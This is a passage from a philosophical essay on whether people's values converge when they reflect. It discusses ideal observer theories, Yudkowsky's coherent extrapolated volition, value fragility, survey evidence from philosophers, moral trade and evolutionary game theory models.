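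Fred's volition is what he would want if he not only knew more but also "thought faster", which includes thinking better as well as longer, and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", so the AI should predict what they would think after long contact with one another rather than what each would think in isolation.

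The AI would then act where people's volitions cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it were 80% likely that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill everyone's life with them. Later in the same document he demotes these rules, because a starting procedure that demanded too much agreement would be hard to replace with a better one.

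| | Who reflects? | Under what conditions? | Must they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | An ordinary person | Calm judgement, and a fit between cases and principles | No |
| Firth | Any ideal observer | All non-moral facts, vivid imagination, impartiality, consistency | Yes |
| Railton | An informed version of the person whose good is in question | Full information, no errors in reasoning | No |
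| Smith | Every fully rational person | True beliefs and good deliberation | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity | More knowledge, better thinking, self-improvement, one another's company | Largely |

The last of these looks like the convergence view but lacks an essential part of it. The procedure starts from human beings, so the man has a say and the alien does not, even though she would agree with most of us. Yudkowsky would let humanity decide later whether to admit other creatures, such as chimpanzees. He also distinguishes the human from the "humane", by which he means what we, being human, wish we were. Someone who holds the origin view can accept all of this. She can say that our wish to be better is one of our values, and that she wants it fulfilled because it is ours.

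### Does agreement make something good?

The convergence view can treat agreement after reflection either as evidence that something is good anyway or as what makes it good. The first is like ten surveyors measuring a mountain separately and getting the same height. Their agreement is evidence of how high it is, but a surveyor who dissents may be right. The second is like the ten members of a chess club agreeing on an annual fee of £20. Their agreement makes that the fee, so a member who insists that it is really £30 is confused.

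Firth, Railton and Smith all hold that the idealised response makes claims about value true. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) places ideal observer theories in the same broad family as theories on which God's commands or preferences determine what is right. Plato asked whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it, and the same question therefore applies to ideal observers. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is compatible with either answer, because a person can use it to look for moral truths or can take moral truth to consist in whatever she reaches by using it.

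Coherent extrapolated volition is harder to classify. A commenter on the LessWrong article *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that ideal advisor theories are about what goodness is, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is only a way of approximating it. Yudkowsky does say that the AI's output would have "no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. But he also says the best he can do is take the answer he would give under his idealised conditions and call it the right one. So the AI might be wrong about what that answer is, but he has no further standard for judging the answer itself.

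Someone who treats agreement as evidence has to ask how likely it would be if there were nothing to find. Let T be the hypothesis that some values are good whatever anyone thinks and that reflection tends to discover them, and let A be the discovery that reflective people agree. By Bayes's rule,

P(T | A) / P(not-T | A) = [P(A | T) / P(A | not-T)] × [P(T) / P(not-T)]

Suppose we think T is 50% likely to be true, and that people would be 90% likely to agree with it if it were. If they would be only 10% likely to agree with it if it were false, their agreement raises the probability of T to 90%. But if people share so many instincts that they would be 80% likely to agree with T even if it were false, their agreement raises its probability to only about 53%. These figures are invented, but they show why the alien matters so much to this version of the view. She doesn't share our instincts, so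 her agreement is stronger evidence for T than another human's would be.

The two versions also differ about what would follow if every thoughtful creature came to prize cruelty. On the evidential version, they would all have been misled. If agreement itself makes things good, cruelty would be good, unless we fix the standard to the agreement that reflective beings actually reach, which raises the same problems here as it did for Lewis's theory. If reflective creatures never agreed, we would lose one source of evidence about value on the evidential version, but on Smith's there would be no moral reasons at all.

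### Why should better conditions matter?

David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" that people who think attitudes make things good are not entitled to appeal to the attitudes we would have under better conditions. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. Enoch compares idealising a person's attitudes to changing the battery in a watch. We change the battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a weak battery makes the watch less accurate. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and a new battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear what better information would improve.

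Enoch considers other justifications for idealising. It does give more plausible results, since it implies that it is bad for a thirsty man to drink poison he thinks is water. But a theorist could design many theories to give plausible results, and that does not explain why informed desires should have authority. Lewis pointed out that we already try to imagine a thing more fully when we are unsure of its value. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that the thing already has a value for us to discover. He makes an exception for people who admit that this assumption is mistaken and propose to reform it. Sobel says that several leading defenders of idealisation offered their theories as reforms of this kind, which makes Enoch's conclusion less damaging than it first appears.

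Sobel's main reply is that we idealise to learn about the options, not about their value. Suppose a company wants to know which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. It might have her cleanse her palate between samples, change the order of the flavours and hide the results from the staff until the end. These precautions ensure that if she prefers peach, she is responding to how peach tastes and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. They don't assume that there is a correct flavour for her to like. Similarly, another woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants a marriage she has imagined. If her good depends on what she wants, it makes sense to ask what she would want if she knew what the marriage would be like.

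Enoch also claimed that anyone who ties a person's good to her desires should start with the desires she actually has, because a good she did not want would be alien to her. Sobel replies that a person who has never tried pineapple may love it once she does, and that this good would not then be alien to her. Enoch defended his position again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve. In his view, philosophers who take a person's good to depend on her attitudes have to idealise those attitudes, but not in the way most of them suppose.

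Sobel's reply works for pineapple and for marriage, but the convergence view needs reflection to do more than forecast accurately. The man who wants a few great people to rule may know exactly what it would be like to live under them, including for those at the bottom, and still want it. A woman torn between loyalty to her brother and honesty towards the police may know every relevant fact and still not know which should give way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if facts alone cannot settle what to want for its own sake, then knowing all the facts will not settle it either. People who want reflection to resolve such conflicts usually add further conditions, such as empathy, coherence or a calm mood. They then face Enoch's question again, because they have to explain why a judgement made calmly should count for more than one made in the heat of the moment.

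### Could there be an ideal advisor?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the idea that we could judge our options well if we could see all the lives we might live. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper separates two objections in it. One is that a person may have no reason to listen to an advisor who is a version of himself with this full view. Suppose a man freely points out his friends' faults and feels no sympathy for the people he embarrasses. To understand fully what he does to them, his advisor would need the sympathy that he lacks. The advisor would then want him to be gentler, but the man might reasonably ask why he should care. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary version of himself, obsessed with chocolate, wants him to order a chocolate pie.

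The other objection is that no single person could appreciate all the lives that an advisor has to compare. Choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves a person's palate unchanged, but a woman who chooses between a life of close attention to others and a life of not noticing them is also choosing which capacities to develop, and she needs different capacities to appreciate each life from the inside. An advisor who could take on all of them might have no settled character left with which to prefer one life. Sobel had similarly argued that an advisor who had experienced a thousand possible first kisses could no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody does. Murphy (1999) reports that Sobel thought the limits that full information removes play a fundamental part in how we come to value things at all.

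Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply to theories that demand complete knowledge, but not to a theory that asks what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's further worry that an advisor built from a person's present motives would ignore the kind of person she wants to become. He suggests treating her ideals as part of her motivation from the start. Others would replace the single advisor with a parliament, in which versions of a person who developed along different paths vote and make trades. This deals with the problem of the first kisses, because each member needs to remember only one. But somebody has to choose the voting rule, and the members may disagree about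 which rule to use.

These objections were aimed at theories of what is good for one person, but they raise a harder problem for the convergence view, because the alien's advisor would have to appreciate company and ours would have to appreciate solitary hunting. If we keep adding capacities to both advisors, they may well come to agree, but by then so little of either starting point may be left that we can learn nothing about human values or the alien's from their agreement. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it had full information. Perhaps we could enlarge an ant's mind step by step until it held the values we would reach after a lifetime's reflection, but few people would conclude that the ant's present values matter because of where they lead. A defender of the convergence view therefore has to say how much help a mind can have before the result no longer counts as where its own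 reflection leads.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that nobody today could understand. He says the patterns are a little like happiness and probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The thought experiment assumes that Carlsmith would agree after the same enhancement. But he would also become an egoist if he read a certain persuasive novel, and he does not take that as proof that egoism is right.

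### How could we recognise the right endpoint?

Nothing in the toy equation makes +1 a better endpoint than −1. So anyone who says that reflection leads humans to good values needs a reason to call those values good beyond the fact that reflection leads to them.

She might say that it is good because it matches moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. This gives her an answer to Enoch, since reflection would then be like changing the battery in the watch. It also lets her say that the man is simply wrong, however well he has reasoned. But she has to accept that such facts exist and, on one version of realism, that they are something beyond the facts about the natural world. *The despair of normative realism bot* explains that "natural" here means roughly the sort of thing we would expect to find in our best scientific picture of the world, and notes that the boundary is hard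 to draw. Even if such facts exist, nobody can check an endpoint against a list of them, so in practice we would have to judge it by our present moral beliefs and whatever support we could find for them. Human values would also matter because they were true or led towards the truth, not because of reflection, so a shortcut to the same values without reflection would do just as well.

She might say instead that an endpoint is the right one if the people who reach it approve of how they got there. Write R(p) for the values that a person reaches by following procedure p, and E(v) for the procedure that someone with values v would recommend. A procedure endorses itself when

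E(R(p)) = p

A school that beats its pupils fails this test if the pupils grow up to think that nobody should beat children, but many procedures pass. Suppose a young man is about to spend ten years in either a silent monastery or a debating society. If he joins the monastery, he will come to value stillness and recommend monasteries; if he joins the debating society, he will come to value argument and recommend debating societies. He will endorse whichever choice he makes, so that endorsement gives him no reason to prefer either one now. Brainwashing can also pass, as Carlsmith notes, if it leaves its victims convinced that it showed them the truth.

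Yudkowsky tries to avoid this circle by going in stages. He first asks what we would mean by wisdom if we knew more and thought faster, rather than if we were wiser, because the second question would require us to know already what wisdom is. The improved definition is then used in the next round, and the answer may eventually stop changing. He concedes that different starting definitions might settle into different "self-consistent attractors", each best by its own standard. He would be happy with any of them, provided that it was a nice place to live. Self-endorsement cannot rule out any of these attractors, so he needs the proviso, which depends on somebody's idea of what is nice.

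So she may have to say that the right endpoint is the one we would endorse. If "we" means people as they are now, this test is too strict. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most campaigners against slavery would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. If they could have vetoed the future, they would have rejected much of what we now think of as progress. He nevertheless considers letting one broad-minded person look at the outcome and approve or reject it before anyone starts his AI.

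If "we" means people who have already reflected, we have to say how they reflected, which was the question we began with. Carlsmith thinks there is no good answer. If we use the methods of reflection that people favour now, we treat those preferences as beyond criticism, even though some people would prefer to stop inquiring as soon as they felt sure, and would stay wrong forever. If we use the methods that people would favour after reflecting well, we first need an account of what reflecting well is. If we try to check every step, we can always ask for another check. He considers a standard on which ten copies of a person think about each question for a thousand years, and asks why there should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

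Our present attitudes can still rule out some endpoints. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which doubts that coherent extrapolated volition has a single limit, argues that human moral intuitions give only a partial ranking of outcomes. It is clear from these intuitions that an AI should not kill everyone, but they give little or no guidance on many unfamiliar choices, so many very different endpoints would be consistent with them. Carlsmith accepts this kind of vagueness. He thinks hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to torture cats, even if they disagreed about much else, so he can rely on them for that much.

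### What is left of the disagreement?

If there are independent moral facts, the two views clearly differ. The convergence view says that human values matter because they lead towards those facts, while the origin view says that they would still matter even if they led elsewhere. But if the right endpoint is the one that we would endorse, both views appeal to our attitudes. Lewis's theory already favoured the alien over the man when "we" meant the people who would value as we do on reflection. The convergence view now favours her for much the same reason. I doubt the two sides still have much to disagree about over what makes her endpoint good.

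The two sides can still disagree about what to do. Suppose we learn that long reflection would lead us to give up friendship and music for Carlsmith's patterns of light, and that we would be glad we had done so. Someone who cares about human values because of where they lead has a strong reason to help bring that world about, even though she cannot yet see its appeal. Someone attached to the things we value now, as Cohen was to existing things of value, has a reason to resist. Both are considering human rather than alien values, so they disagree about whether our present values or our future ones should decide.

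The two views may also treat disagreement with outsiders differently. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are writing a powerful AI and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He thinks he and the terrorists would each advise the other not to trust their present opinions, to ask what they would want if they knew more, and to include everyone in the world. Each side expects this procedure to prove it right, and at least one will be disappointed, but both have a reason to accept it. The same reasoning seems to apply to an alien civilisation that shares our fear of being wrong. A defender of the convergence view can include the aliens in the process because they may notice what we have missed. Someone who wants to preserve what is ours can also take the aliens' advice, but has a reason to leave the final decision to humans.

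A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, along with the parts of him that would produce it. A defender of the origin view can agree, because the friend's present values are his own and he has no duty to follow them wherever they lead. This is harder to say on the convergence view, because if the friend rejects his idealised self, he has to argue either that his reflection went wrong somewhere or that its endpoint is bad by some other standard, and he may have only his present values to appeal to.

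## Do people's values converge when they reflect?

Carlsmith's friend worried about where his own reflection might lead him. He could worry just as much about where other people's might lead them, since he will have to share the future with them. How much he should worry depends on how far apart people's values would end up and how much the differences would matter. Rough agreement is enough if two people with slightly different values would each be happy in the other's ideal world, but they need to agree almost exactly if each would find the other's ideal world empty.

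### How much do small differences matter?

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that leaving out a single human value could be enough to make the future worthless. He would be glad of a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks one missing value could prevent such a future. For example, a mind that shared every human value but never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of helping a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone. He also imagines a world full of real discoveries in which nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

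Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition. Trying new things is useful, but that justifies only a limited amount of exploring. Someone who moves to a new town and cares only about eating well should try restaurants until further searching is not worth the trouble, and then eat at the best one every night. Humans want novelty for its own sake, and he attributes this to the particular way we evolved.

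In each of these examples, one value is missing entirely. A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose a world divides its resources between friendship and discovery, in shares f and d that add up to 1. A woman who gives friendship the weight a might rate the world by

V = f^a × d^(1−a)

Her favorite world would then be one in which f = a. Suppose her a is 0.4 and she has to live in a world that suits somebody else perfectly.

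| Weight the other person gives to friendship | That person's ideal world | Its value to her, compared with her own ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% friendship, 60% discovery | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% friendship, 40% discovery | 92% |
| 0.9 | 90% friendship, 10% discovery | 47% |
| 1 | All friendship | 0% |

She would lose almost nothing if someone who weighs the two goods a little differently shaped the world, but she would lose everything if someone with no interest in discovery did. The loss is total only because she multiplies the two goods. If she added them, a world without discovery would still be worth something to her.

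Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, mentions a similar complaint by the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual kinds of small difference. But he also describes a more general argument for value fragility. A school that judges teachers by their pupils' exam marks will usually reward good teaching, because ordinary teachers whose pupils get high marks tend to teach well. If it searched the whole world for the person who could produce the highest marks, it would probably find someone who steals the exam papers. Similarly, two sets of values that agree about every ordinary choice may favour very different worlds once somebody can pursue one of them without limit. Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, since its defenders still have to explain when and why the two sets of values stop agreeing.

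Yudkowsky was worried about machines, such as an imaginary one that wants only to make paperclips, but his argument applies to any difference in values. Carlsmith asks why differences between people should be an exception. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a machine that supplies perfect illusions. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be to Yudkowsky roughly what the paperclip machine is to everyone else. Classical and negative utilitarians often move in the same circles and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty because they care above all about ending suffering. Classical utilitarians could also disagree among themselves about exactly which pleasure to produce. Two egoists disagree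 from the start, because each wants the good things for himself.

Yudkowsky's explanation of how a machine's values could go wrong also seems to fit people. An engineer with a false belief about a bridge may discover her mistake when the bridge collapses. If she adopts a bad value, no such event shows her the mistake, so her reflection could take her in many directions without anything correcting her.

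This argument implies that we can trust nobody. A man should fear his neighbours' values, and even his own after he reads a book or falls in love, since either might change him slightly. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, but describes it to show where the premises lead. He thinks many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. The weakest premise seems to be that any small difference in values is ruinous. A book seldom removes a value altogether and usually just changes how much a person cares about something, which does little harm in the table.

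### Can people diverge without ruining each other's futures?

Carlsmith has since separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, value fragility, is the claim that if two people have slightly different values after reflection, a world built single-mindedly around one person's values will be nearly worthless to the other. The second, which he calls extremely non-convergent reflection, is the claim that people whose values start out slightly different will still have at least somewhat different values after they reflect. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

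Values that converge on reflection may still be fragile. Suppose two brothers begin with different ideas about happiness, and after long thought both conclude that the same precise kind of experience is best. Each would be delighted with the other's ideal world. But if one brother had stopped thinking a year earlier, with a slightly different experience in mind, and had filled the world with that, the other might have found it worthless.

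Suppose two sisters start by giving equal weight to friendship and discovery. After reflecting, one gives friendship a weight of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. Their values have diverged, but each would still rate the other's ideal world 92% as good as her own.

We have reason to despair of one another only if both claims are true. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of a single person would often reach the same values, and he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal worlds pretty great, but he gives no evidence for either impression. He makes a better case that some values are not fragile. People who care mainly about preventing suffering can be fairly content with any world that contains none, even a dull one. And a little concern for what others want can benefit them a lot. In the table, someone who gives discovery only a tenth of the weight leaves the woman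 with nearly half of what she could have had.

### Is there a broad basin around human values?

People who start out with mistaken values might also correct them over time. The forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, by the programmer and writer Wei Dai, asks whether they would. It starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument about machines that people can correct. If an assistant has a distorted copy of its employer's values and simply acts on it, the distortion will probably persist. If the assistant instead wants the employer to get what she wants, it knows she would prefer an accurate copy and will help her fix the errors, so it only has to start close enough for this correction to work.

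Wei Dai noticed that the employer is in much the same position as her assistant. If people can be wrong about their own values, she has a distorted copy of them too, and the argument works only if she tends to correct herself. She might give too much weight to the ideology of her time, avoid hearing arguments against her views, admire people for being morally certain, or choose advisers who agree with her. She might also damage her judgement by accident, for instance through a new and overpowering experience.

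One commenter guessed that the basin is thick in some dimensions and thin in others. In this person's view, it is harder to be mistaken about broad principles of learning and thinking than about particular moral questions, and good principles tend to correct themselves. We can put this in a small model. Let x stand for the quality of someone's moral opinions, with 1 as the best possible, and let m stand for how well she responds to criticism:

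dx/dt = m(1 − x)

If m is positive, x approaches 1 from any starting point. If m is negative, x moves away from 1 unless it starts there. A man with terrible opinions who enjoys hearing objections (x = −50, m = 0.1) keeps improving toward x = 1, while a man with nearly perfect opinions who punishes anyone who disagrees with him (x = 0.99, m = −0.1) gets steadily worse. The basin has no limit in x but has a sharp edge at m = 0.

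The model keeps m fixed, but real people's openness changes. Several of Wei Dai's examples are pressures that would lower it. A community that admires moral certainty teaches its members to stop listening, and they may cross the edge without changing a single moral opinion. The model also assumes that there is only one stable outcome. Another commenter imagined people and an advanced AI influencing each other over many generations, with everyone approving of each step at the time, and thought it would be astonishing if only one such outcome were possible.

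### What have researchers observed?

Nobody has seen a person finish reflecting on their values. But if reflection pulled everyone towards the same values, we might hope to see some sign of it among people who think about ethics for a living.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from October and November 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers (23%) completed. One question asked about the three main families of moral theory: deontology (which starts from duties), consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Respondents could endorse more than one answer. The figures below, which also draw on PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, give the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

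| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Moral realism | Realism 62%, antirealism 26% |
| Divert a trolley to save five people and kill one? | Divert 63%, don't 13% |
| Push a man in front of a trolley to save five? | Push 22%, don't 56% |
| Enter a machine that gives perfect illusory experiences? | Yes 13%, no 77% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
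| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |

Philosophers agree much more about some particular cases than about the moral theories meant to explain them. Among those who endorsed a single answer, two picked at random would favour the same moral theory about 34% of the time, but would give the same verdict on abortion about 76% of the time. Random guesses would match 33% of the time on theories, where there are three answers, and 50% on abortion, where there are two, so only the verdicts on abortion show much agreement. This fits Carlsmith's point, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, that people build moral theories to match the same familiar verdicts. Agreement about those verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the theories would agree in unfamiliar cases.

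Most philosophers think there are moral facts, but they remain divided over what those facts are, so the majority for realism doesn't show that they are converging either.

A better test would compare people who have reflected more with people who have reflected less. Bourget and Chalmers found that 44.9% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 48.7% of those who specialise in normative ethics. They cite an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. Specialists seem a little more likely to object to eating meat, though in the larger survey this only brings them closer to an even split. We also can't tell whether studying ethics changed their minds, since people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

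The survey records opinions at one point in time, among philosophers who mostly share a language and a tradition. Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they do not claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, in which the wording of a case affected even professional philosophers, comes closer to testing reflection. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case before answering, and this did not reduce the effects of wording or order. Years of thought might do more than a short delay, but they could also entrench the effects of order. A philosopher who happens to meet the switch case first may build a theory around her verdict and then judge everything else by it.

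Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people more time to reflect. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. If opinions about a carbon tax are closer together by the end, the participants' values may have converged, but they may instead have learned what the tax would cost or wanted to get on with the others at their table.

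A change in the average is even less informative. If two people rate a policy 4 and 6 out of 10, and the second later raises their rating to 10, the average rises from 5 to 7 while the gap between them triples. To learn whether values converge, researchers would have to ask people what they value for its own sake, follow them for years, and measure how widely they differ.

### Do people agree because they have reflected?

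The surveyors who measured the mountain gave good evidence of its height because they worked separately. If each had looked at the others' notes, ten matching answers would be worth little more than one. Most moral agreement is of this second kind. Philosophers read the same books, teach one another and decide whom to hire. Suppose that any two respondents' answers had a correlation of just 0.1. The 1,785 answers would then be about as informative as ten independent ones, since

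1,785 / (1 + 1,784 × 0.1) ≈ 10

The correlation is invented, but a small one is enough to make a large survey much less impressive.

People also have practical reasons to agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, points out that anyone who acts on very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Outward conformity can then change what people believe. Leaders of the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government pressed the Church hard to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who knew only the result might think that Mormons and other Americans had reasoned their way to the same view.

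Seeking status can lead people to agree or to disagree. In a congregation or a political party, people gain status by defending what everyone already believes. Philosophers often gain it by finding new objections, so the survey may exaggerate how much they would disagree if nobody were watching. Conformity makes people's present agreement weak evidence that they would converge if left alone, but it does not show that they would diverge.

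### The case against convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would, even under fairly good conditions, come to hold an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it. Present agreement does not reassure them, partly because people agree mostly about things that are useful for many purposes. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support better hospitals. But once everyone is healthy, the first may want to put people into a state of constant bliss in which they hardly want anything, and the second may be appalled.

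They also think people have reflected too little for their agreement to mean much. Two walkers who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they keep going for a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. The forum version of *Convergence and Compromise* suggests a model in which each person's views wander at random in a plane, starting from the same point. If σ measures how quickly they wander, the average distance between two people after time t is

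σ√(πt)

With σ = 1, they are about 1.8 units apart at t = 1 and 17.7 units apart at t = 100.

People in this model drift apart because nothing pulls them towards a common point. If we add such a pull, with strength k, the average distance between them never exceeds σ√(π/2k), however long they reflect. For k = 0.5, that limit is about 1.8σ. So the model is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but we need another argument to show that people will diverge.

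Forethought's main argument is that we should not expect convergence whether or not moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth to strike most people as strange. If moral judgements necessarily bring some motivation, people may avoid learning what morality requires, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If they do not, everyone might learn the truth and ignore it. (Respondents to the philosophers' survey split almost evenly on this, 41% to 39%.)

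If there are no such facts, reflection doesn't give people enough to settle the details. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experience is best, or which sort of brain produces it most efficiently. They might also resolve conflicts among their values differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare expecting them to agree to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

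But if the options close to the best one are nearly as good, the two people do not have to pick the same one. The argument therefore needs some form of value fragility. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend one elsewhere in the same series, arguing that the vast majority of experiences are less than half as valuable, for the resources they use, as the very best. If they are right, this shows only that good experiences are rare, not that an experience very similar to the best one would be poor, which is what matters when two people nearly agree.

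The part of the argument that assumes realism is about motivation more than belief. Suppose a man buying his partner a birthday present suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would no longer think his partner's interests mattered more than anyone else's. He may well buy the present anyway. The values people like him live by might never converge, even if they would all reach the same values through reflection.

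Some readers of the essay replied that after reflecting they would expect to want other people to get what they want, especially people like themselves. That would bring everyone's values closer together even if there were no moral facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that after so much change people may have little in common, and compare the hope to a six-year-old's belief that she and her classmate will always be best friends. The comparison is a reason to doubt that people will stay alike, but people can care about each other without having similar values. A woman can want an old school friend to be happy long after they have stopped liking the same things.

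A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* raised a different objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. Since they themselves think society will probably miss the island, the reader would rather improve the ship, so that society moves reliably towards better waters. In the same thread, Moorhouse agrees that a future far short of the best could still be wonderful by present standards. If so, we might lose most of what was possible because values failed to converge, and still have a future that nearly everyone alive today would welcome.

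### Could trade replace convergence?

People who disagree can still make bargains. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but both think the trade makes the world better. Pelc (2025) develops a formal account of such exchanges in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* and argues that they depend on moral differences, which people usually see as a barrier to dealing with one another.

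Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is a more promising route to a near-best future than convergence. Trade needs only a minority to find the right values and care about them, perhaps as few as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. If most people wanted a pleasant life in this galaxy and a few wanted to spread happiness as widely as possible, the few could have the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

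This works because the two groups want different things. Suppose instead that two groups each own half of everything, and each wants as much as possible for its own project. If they keep to their own halves, each gets 50% of its ideal, so both gain from pooling their resources only if each then gets more than 50%. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might gain a lot, because they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods would gain nothing, because no act of worship serves both. Partial convergence can therefore make trade harder. The two worshippers agree with each other far more than with an environmentalist, but each could more easily bargain with the environmentalist.

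Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can demand his money by threatening to mistreat them. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, this lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points. But if they count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs the good from the other 99%. Will MacAskill lists threats among the main dangers in a summary of the essay. Leaving the worst outcomes aside, he guesses that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is only 5–10% of what it could be.

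Someone who holds the origin view may find trade attractive because it gives her values a share of the future without requiring anyone else to adopt them. A defender of the convergence view can also accept trade, but only as a means, because a bargain reflects what people want and how much power they have. For example, a small group of tyrants could make a trade that satisfied all of them.

It is also hard to see what bargain we should strike with the man who wants a few great people to rule. We might offer him a territory and let volunteers join him, but he also wants power over people who have not volunteered, and nobody else is entitled to give him that power. Before people can bargain, they have to agree on what belongs to whom and which threats are not allowed, and they may not have converged on those moral questions.

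## What does evolutionary game theory say about which values arise?

Bargaining depends on rules about property and threats that hardly anyone has negotiated. Most people picked them up from parents and neighbours, or copied whoever seemed to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads in this way. It began in biology, where successful animals leave more young, but "evolution" here can also mean change in beliefs and norms (*Evolutionary Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). If a few general facts about living together push any population towards the same norms, human norms may be less accidental than they seem.

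### How do strategies spread?

Imagine a large population whose members meet in pairs at random. Each person follows one strategy, and how well she does depends on her own strategy and her partner's. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that follows strategy i, Uᵢ the average payoff of those people, and Ū the average payoff of everyone. The replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, is the equation

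dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū)

A strategy with a higher payoff than the population average becomes more common, and one with a lower payoff becomes rarer. The change is also proportional to xᵢ, the strategy's share of the population, because a strategy with more followers has more people to pass it on. If xᵢ is zero it stays at zero, so the model never introduces a new strategy.

In biology, the payoffs are offspring, while in a culture they are whatever success leads other people to imitate someone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, notes that several models of learning by imitation lead to this same equation. He considers it a natural starting point but not a complete account.

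Rousseau described a group of hunters waiting for a deer. Each of them knows that he has to stay at his post, but if a hare runs past, he will leave to chase it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats this story as a prototype of the social contract. Suppose two people who hunt stag together get 4 each, someone who hunts stag alone gets 0, and someone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other person does. If a share p of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4p on average and hare hunters earn 3. The replicator equation becomes

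dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4p − 3)

Stag hunting spreads only if more than 3/4 of people already hunt stag. A village that starts at 80% will end up with everyone hunting stag, and one that starts at 70% will end up with everyone hunting hare. People in the second village are no lazier or less kind than those in the first, and they would all rather eat venison, but none of them can count on enough others to hunt stag.

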